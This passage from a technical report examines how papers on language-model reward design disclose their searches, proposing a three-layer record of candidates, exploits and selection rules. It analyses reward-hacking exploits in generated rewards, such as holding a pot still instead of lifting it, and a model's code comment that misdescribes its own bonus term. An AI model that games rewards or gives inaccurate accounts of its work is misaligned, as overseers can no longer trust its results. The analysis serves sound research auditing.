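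The same formula works for the 16 independent candidates in a first round, but not for a full evolutionary search, because later candidates depend on earlier ones. The budget curve for a full search has to come from running searches of different lengths, each repeated several times.

Ma and colleagues report that one Eureka search took less than a day on a machine with eight graphics processors. They ran five searches per task, which together involved up to 400 training runs. To publish a retrained score for every search, they would have needed at most 20 more runs per task, five for each of the other four winning rewards.

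## What a complete reward history contains, and what published papers disclose

A *reward history* is the full record of candidates, exploits, revisions and selection decisions behind a reported result. A search that trains hundreds of policies produces more records than a paper can print, and most readers need only a small part of them, so the format below splits the history into three layers. The format is this report's own synthesis, not an adopted standard.

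```
PAPER      search budget, for the method and for its baselines
           number of candidates with each outcome
           table of exploits, with the number of candidates examined
           selection rule
           scores on fresh seeds and from repeated searches

APPENDIX   lineage of the winner, as differences between versions
           representative failures

ARCHIVE    every candidate, prompt, reply, feedback text and score
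           every detector warning
           selected rollouts
```

Someone who only wants to judge the result can stop after the first layer. The archive is for people who want to check it.

### Counts in the paper

A search budget needs defined units, because researchers count the same search differently. One Eureka search takes 80 queries according to Sun and colleagues' figures, but an average of 4.6 calls across nine robot tasks according to *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025). The counts probably differ because one request can return 16 replies, so both may describe a similar amount of generated code. Counting candidate reward functions would avoid the problem.

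Yang and colleagues propose URDP, a system in which a language model writes the reward terms and a numerical optimiser chooses their weights. They report that URDP needs 52.4% as many training runs as Eureka. The table shows the averages used to calculate that figure.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Eureka, runs per task | URDP, runs per task | URDP as share of Eureka |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac | 9 | 68.7 | 39.5 | 58% |
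| Dexterity | 20 | 80.1 | 57.8 | 72% |
| ManiSkill2 | 6 | 98.7 | 32.3 | 33% |

Dividing the total of one column of averages by the total of the other gives 52.4%, but this counts the six ManiSkill2 tasks as much as the 20 Dexterity tasks. Over all 35 tasks, URDP used about 61% as many runs. Readers can calculate the 61% figure only because the paper reports the averages for each benchmark.

The counts also seem to stop at the round with the best result. A team starting a new search doesn't know in advance which round that will be, so it has to run some later rounds to find out.

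A reward history should also record the tuning budget for each baseline. Wang and colleagues compared their loop, which could try up to four rewards per seed, with Random Network Distillation, a method that gives the agent a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. With the bonus weight fixed at 0.1, Random Network Distillation solved the smaller key-and-door task, DoorKey-5×5, in 13.2% of episodes. They later tried three weights, and 0.01 gave 100%, though none of the three solved DoorKey-8×8. A reader who saw only the 13.2% figure would have blamed the method for a badly chosen weight.

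The counts of candidates should add up to the number that the model generated, which means giving each candidate exactly one outcome:

```
did not run
skipped before training, as a duplicate or after a failed check
trained, not examined
trained and examined: exploit found
trained and examined: did not learn
trained and examined: did the task
```

The "not examined" line matters because, without it, readers may assume that a candidate nobody looked at was harmless.

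Candidates that are never trained can matter too. URDP compares the 16 candidates in a round and groups any whose text or meaning is more than 95% similar. It then trains one randomly chosen member of each group and discards the rest. This saves training, but two nearly identical programs can reward opposite things. The robot-hand reward that added the distance to the fingertips would differ by one character from a version that subtracted it. A text comparison would group the two together, and URDP would pick one at random to train. The averages reported for URDP include the number of training runs but not the number of discarded candidates, so readers can't tell how often this could have happened.

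Percentages need totals for the same reason. Yang and colleagues report that performance fell during Eureka's search in 23% of Isaac tasks and during URDP's in 1%. There are only nine Isaac tasks, so one task would be 11%. The percentages must refer to something else, perhaps rounds or repeated searches, and reporting each count with its total would have made clear which.

The paper should also report results for tasks where the method lost. Wang and colleagues report results for all nine of their grid worlds. On LavaGap, where the agent must cross a grid without stepping in lava, the success rate was 54.4% with the loop and 64.4% with the environment's own reward. On FourRooms, a navigation task, the rates were 23.3% and 27.2%. Someone who read only the DoorKey-8×8 results would expect the loop to help much more reliably than it does.

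The counts should also include unfinished runs. For the two locomotion tasks, the revised loop's averages cover the "first 6 completed" of ten planned seeds. If this means the first six to finish, the sample could be biased, because a bad Hopper policy that falls over early has short episodes, so a run with a fixed number of episodes finishes sooner. If it means the first six in the list of seeds, finishing time doesn't bias the sample.

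### The winner's ancestors

The reward lineage that Chang and colleagues print for one R²E search is a good starting point for the appendix. In that search, two robot hands have to lift a pot by its handles, and no candidate succeeded in the first round. The paper shows one first-round reward, then the versions written under the Explorer, Guardian and Evolver prompts.

The first reward pays up to 0.5 per step for keeping the pot still, wherever it is. It also pays for bringing the pot closer to the goal, but that term fades quickly with distance. At 0.4 metres from the goal, it is worth

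$$2e^{-0.4/0.1} = 2e^{-4} \approx 0.04$$

per step. Leaving the pot on the table therefore earns far more than starting to lift it. This could have led to an exploit in which the hands hold the handles and never lift. It is also possible that the hands never reached the handles at all. The paper gives only the task score of zero, so readers can't tell which happened.

The Explorer's version rewards stillness only near the goal and adds a bonus for moving the pot upwards. The Guardian then adjusted the numbers, mainly as follows.

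| Setting | Explorer | Guardian |
|---|---|---|
| Fading of the grasp term with distance | 8 | 6 |
| Fading of the goal term with distance | 5 | 4 |
| Upward speed that earns a bonus | no limit | up to 1 |
| Weight of the upward bonus | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Distance from the goal at which stillness pays | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Weight of the stillness bonus | 1.5 | 1.2 |

The new limit on upward speed is stricter, but the new distance threshold is looser, so the stillness bonus now starts earlier. The accompanying text describes the new thresholds as stricter and says that they prevent exploitation and "early triggering".

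The speed limit closes a gap in the code. Under the Explorer's version, a hand that shook the pot up and down below the goal would earn the upward bonus on every upstroke and lose nothing on the way down. At a speed of $v$, with half the time spent moving up, this averages $v$ per step. Holding the pot still at the goal earns 3.5 from the goal and stillness terms, so shaking would earn more above about 3.5 metres per second. Robot hands may never have moved a pot that fast. The paper doesn't report any policy shaking the pot, so the edit could be a response to observed shaking or only a precaution.

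The last step combines the Guardian's reward with another member of the pool. The result includes an "efficiency bonus", which is meant to discourage unnecessary hand movement, according to the comment above it. But the code calculates `hand_movement` by adding the distances between the hands and the handles, which the grasp term already uses, so the bonus is a second reward for staying close to the handles. Hands that hold on tightly while shaking the pot would get the full bonus.

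The main problem with letting the same model summarise a search is that it may repeat inaccurate comments from its own code. For example, if the comments on the winning reward function wrongly claim that it discourages wasted movement, a summary based on them would repeat the error, and a reader without the code could not notice. Model-written summaries can still help people find their way around a large archive, but a script should calculate the counts and print the code differences directly from the saved files. Anyone who publishes a model's summary should label it as model-written and link each statement to the candidate it describes.

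R²E's prompts also make the reasons for edits hard to recover. All three roles must output only code, with "no explanations", so the code comments often give the only stated reason for a change.

A paper can print a lineage without a long appendix. Chang and colleagues print six complete functions, including the Guardian's version twice. Only nine lines of code differ between the Explorer's and Guardian's versions, so printing the first function and a list of changed lines would have taken much less space. They could have used the saved space to add each version's score and the origin of the Evolver's second parent, both of which are missing from the lineage. They call this search highly representative but don't explain how they chose it. A fixed rule, such as printing the lineage of the search with the median final score, would be more convincing.

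### Failures worth printing

A representative failure should come with enough data to show that something failed. Yang and colleagues print the rewards from four rounds of a Eureka search in which a robot hand turns an object. The normalised scores, on which a human-written reward gets 1, were:

| Round | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1.045 | 0.898 | 1.019 | 0.955 |

The paper uses this example to argue that language models are poor at tuning numbers, since the model changed only the weights and other constants while performance fell. The printed code can support the claim that only constants changed, but the fall in performance is less certain because the scores span only 0.15.

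A rough comparison suggests that chance could produce differences of this size. Chang and colleagues ran Eureka on the same task with a different language model, then trained with the winning reward on five seeds. The results had a standard deviation of 2.32 in the task's own units, or about 0.34 on the normalised scale, which is more than twice the range in the table. The two setups differ, so this doesn't prove that the decline was noise. Training five times with each of the rewards from rounds 2 and 3 would test this directly.

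In a paper about exploits, the most useful failures to show are usually a confirmed exploit, a candidate that failed to learn, and a case that a detector got wrong. One saved episode of each is enough for the appendix if the caption includes how often the behaviour occurred. Authors shouldn't choose only strange or funny failures, because most of the unsuccessful candidates may have done something dull, such as standing still in a corner.

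### The size and limits of an archive

The text of a complete reward history takes little storage, though storage is the usual objection to publishing everything. Chang and colleagues report the number of tokens (the pieces into which a language model divides text) for one five-round search on each of their 14 tasks. The prompts and replies total 1.96 million tokens across all 14 searches. At about four characters per token, that is roughly 8 megabytes for 1,120 candidates.

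Rollouts are larger but still manageable. On one of the two-handed tasks, each step has 422 observed values and 52 action values. Stored as four-byte numbers, a 200-step episode takes about 0.4 megabytes, so five episodes from each of 80 candidates would take about 150 megabytes before compression. Videos and checkpoints can take much more space, so it is sensible to keep them only for the winner, its ancestors and a random sample of other candidates.

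Labour is a stronger objection, because software can save files automatically but someone has to watch the episodes. At a minute each, those 400 episodes would take almost seven hours, and many would need a second viewing. A random sample of 20 candidates reduces this to under two hours. It will miss rare exploits, which is acceptable as long as the paper reports the sample size.

An archive also helps readers find ordinary mistakes. One table in the R²E paper gives Eureka's score on the robot-hand task as 4.93 ± 2.32, and another gives it as 4.93 ± 1.42. The first table also gives 1.42 as the spread for R²E, so the second table's figure for Eureka is probably a copying error. The five individual scores would show which spread is correct.

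Researchers may want a record of failed rewards for their own work. Chang and colleagues list learning from failed rewards as a question for future work, so that later rounds can avoid structures that didn't help. A pool that keeps the five best rewards can't support this for most of a search, but an archive that includes the failed rewards with their scores and behaviours could.

Some environments are confidential, such as a simulator of an unreleased product. A company then has good reason to withhold the environment code and perhaps the reward code, but few of the first layer's entries reveal anything about a product. The company can state that it generated 400 candidates, trained policies on 310, examined 40 and found six exploits. It can describe an exploit by the ratio of its generated return to the return for doing the task, and replace variable names in the lineage. It can also publish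 a checksum of the private archive on the day it submits the paper, so that an outside reviewer who gets access later can confirm that nobody has altered the files.

### A filled-in record for DoorKey-8×8, seed 42

Wang and colleagues document the DoorKey-8×8 run with seed 42 unusually well, so it is a useful test of the format. In the record below, a blank means the paper doesn't give the entry. "Listed" means the paper names this kind of file among those it releases, but those files may not cover this run.

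```
PAPER
model:                   claude-haiku-4-5-20251001, temperature 0.4
model calls:             4, plus any retries
training:                3 probe runs of 500 episodes, 1 full run of 3,000
human edits:
candidates accepted:     4
candidates rejected:
exploits:                1 suspected
candidates examined:
selection rule:          last revision, or earlier if a probe reaches 95%
final score:             99% success
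same reward, new seeds:
repeated searches:       10, mean 97.6%, standard deviation 3.0

APPENDIX
reward 0:                full code; 29% in its probe run
reward 1:                short description; 67%
reward 2:                short description; 78%
reward 3:                full code; no probe run
mean returns:
warnings sent:           none, inferred from the thresholds
example of a failure:

ARCHIVE
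prompts and replies:     listed
code of all rewards:     listed
validator outcomes:      listed
scores and logs:         listed
rollouts:
checkpoints:
```

The paper reports the budget and the selection rule almost completely. Most of what is missing concerns the suspected exploit of the bonus for holding the key, for which the paper gives neither a mean return nor a rollout. The released logs may well include the return. The paper's list of files includes no rollouts, so a reader would probably have to train a policy on reward 0 again to see how it behaves.

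The lineage shows why the middle versions matter. The door bonus is only slightly higher in the last function than in the first, but the description of reward 2 says that the model raised the milestone bonuses to 0.5. If that includes the door, the bonus doubled and then fell again. It also says that reward 2 paid for exploration, and reward 3 removed those payments. (The earlier table of this run's revisions listed changes from the final function under reward 2. This record corrects that. The paper also describes the final function's room-by-room tracking as a way to reset a counter for standing still, not as a guide to exploration.)

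These reversals may be the most informative part of the run. The model may have undone its own edits because of the probe with reward 2, or because it followed the fixed warning against per-step bonuses. The saved reply for reward 3 is the first place to look for the reason.

Run names are also ambiguous. "Seed 42" apparently refers to at least four different loops on DoorKey-8×8 with the same language model: the main run, the two versions with reduced feedback, and the later comparison with the longer prompt. One of the reduced versions reused the main run's first drafts where it could, so two sets of revisions may start from the same reward 0. Each run needs its own identifier, and each candidate's record should include its parent's identifier.

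### What six papers disclose

The next table compares six systems on five parts of the record. "Not found" means that the paper doesn't contain the item. "Not checked" means that finding the answer would require an appendix, supplement or repository outside this comparison. The Text2Reward row is based on the description by Sun and colleagues and on the cases from the Text2Reward paper discussed earlier.

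| System | All candidates released? | Rejections counted? | Exploits described? | Selection rule stated? | Whole searches repeated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eureka (2023) | promised; repository not checked | no total; at least one of the first 16 ran on every task | unwanted gaits in one search with human feedback | yes, best of all rounds | five per task, best one reported |
| Text2Reward (2023) | not checked | not checked | behaviours that users corrected | a person's comments guide the revisions | not checked |
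| CARD (2024) | not checked | compares error rates between methods | one log of grasping without lifting | yes, for the check before training | not checked |
| URDP (2025) | not found in main text; repository not checked | training runs counted, discarded candidates not | falling scores, but no exploits in main text | yes, highest score | not found in main text |
| R²E (2026) | code and data promised; repository not checked | not found | not found | yes, best in the pool | unclear |
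| MiniGrid loop (2026) | listed in the release; files not checked | yes, in the three-model comparison | one with its behaviour, and three types | yes, last revision | ten per task in the main results |

Selection rules are the easiest item to find, because a paper about a search method has to explain how the method picks a reward. Exploits are the hardest, probably because the search can run without anyone looking for them. R²E's prompts tell the model to avoid reward hacking, so its designers expected that exploits could occur, but the paper doesn't report how many did.

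Ma and colleagues promised in 2023 to release all of Eureka's prompts, environments and generated reward functions. This was a strong promise for an early paper, and it covers much of a complete reward history. But the reward functions alone would not show which candidates led to exploits, so a reader would have to train policies on them again to find out.

Whether a paper repeated its search is harder to judge than the column suggests. Chang and colleagues plot the best score found up to each round, "averaged over 5 random seeds". This could mean that they ran five complete searches, or that they ran one search and trained with the best reward from each round on five seeds. Only repeating the complete search would show how much the method's results vary. The second reading better fits their description of the final step, in which they do five new runs with one selected reward, but that description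 doesn't rule out the first.

The Text2Reward row also shows the limits of second-hand information. Sun and colleagues list it with one query per round and human feedback. Yang and colleagues, who used it as a baseline, report 73 to 107 training runs per task. Their version apparently sampled many candidates, so readers may learn little about the original procedure from its results. A paper that reruns another paper's method should also report the search budget for its own version.

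### What a conference checklist asks

Some of these questions already appear in the checklist that authors submit with papers to NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. The R²E paper includes a completed copy with 16 questions.

The eighth question, the closest to a search budget, asks for the computing resources needed to reproduce each experiment. Its guidelines add that authors should disclose whether the whole project needed more, for instance for failed experiments. Chang and colleagues answer "Yes" and point to an appendix that lists how long one search took for each task. Those searches total about 86 hours on a machine with four graphics processors. The paper also reports several dozen other searches, with different pool sizes, language models and budgets, and mentions preliminary experiments that helped set the number of rounds. It gives no total for the project. The answer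 is reasonable for the main question, but the part about failed experiments is easy to miss because it is only a guideline.

Another question is about error bars, and its guidelines tell authors to state what kind of variation the bars capture. That statement could have settled whether the five seeds were searches or training runs, but the answer refers to a results section that doesn't distinguish between them.

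The checklist covers all kinds of machine-learning research, so it understandably has no question about how many candidates the authors tried before they found the reported one, or how many of those they examined for exploits. A reward-design paper could answer every question accurately and still leave most of the first layer blank.

The checklist is more helpful with confidential work. It doesn't allow papers to be rejected simply for omitting code, unless the code is central to the contribution. For closed models, it allows access to be limited, for example to registered users, as long as other researchers have some way to verify the results. The same arrangement would suit a private archive.

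It also addresses the fear that honest authors will look worse. Its guidelines state that reviewers will be "specifically instructed to not penalize honesty concerning limitations". This may help, but it can't completely remove the disadvantage. A hurried reviewer may still prefer a paper from a team that examined only its winning candidate and reported no exploits to one from a team that examined 80 candidates and reported six.

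Reporting how many candidates each team checked makes the comparison fairer. Six exploits among 80 randomly chosen candidates suggest a rate between about 3% and 16%. The second team found none in a sample of one, which is compatible with a rate as high as 95%, so it has shown almost nothing about its search. If a conference required every paper to report both the exploits found and the candidates checked, the careful team would no longer be the only one reporting a result that looks bad.

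Wang and colleagues disclose the failings of their own diagnostic rules and the fact that nobody outside the project had registered their 12 main comparisons in advance. Much of the criticism in the preceding sections was possible only because they published these details, and a less open paper with the same faults might have avoided it.

### A minimum version for small teams

A small team can do most of this. The MiniGrid study has five authors, who list themselves as independent researchers. They trained their policies on ordinary processors and estimate that they spent less than ten dollars in total on language models. The release they describe covers most of the archive.

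With less time than they had, a team could publish seven lines:

```
candidates generated, candidates that ran, candidates trained
total training episodes, including probes and abandoned runs
candidates examined for exploits, and how they were chosen
exploits found, with one sentence on each
rule for choosing the reported reward
scores of that reward on new seeds, one by one
number of complete searches, with every final score
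```

Two files should go with them. The first is a log with one entry for each reply from the model, including replies with no usable code. Each entry needs an identifier, the parent's identifier, the prompt, the reply, the extracted code, the generated return, the fitness score and the outcome. The second file holds text versions of the winner's best and worst episodes and of one episode from each of several randomly chosen candidates.

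The logging should start before the first search. Adding it takes perhaps an hour, and a reply that the software discards can't be recovered. Researchers can generate code differences from the log later, and they can also make videos later if the simulator can replay the saved states.

If the budget is too small for five new training runs, one is still better than none. A team that can run only one complete search should put "1" on the last line, because readers can allow for a small number only if it is reported.
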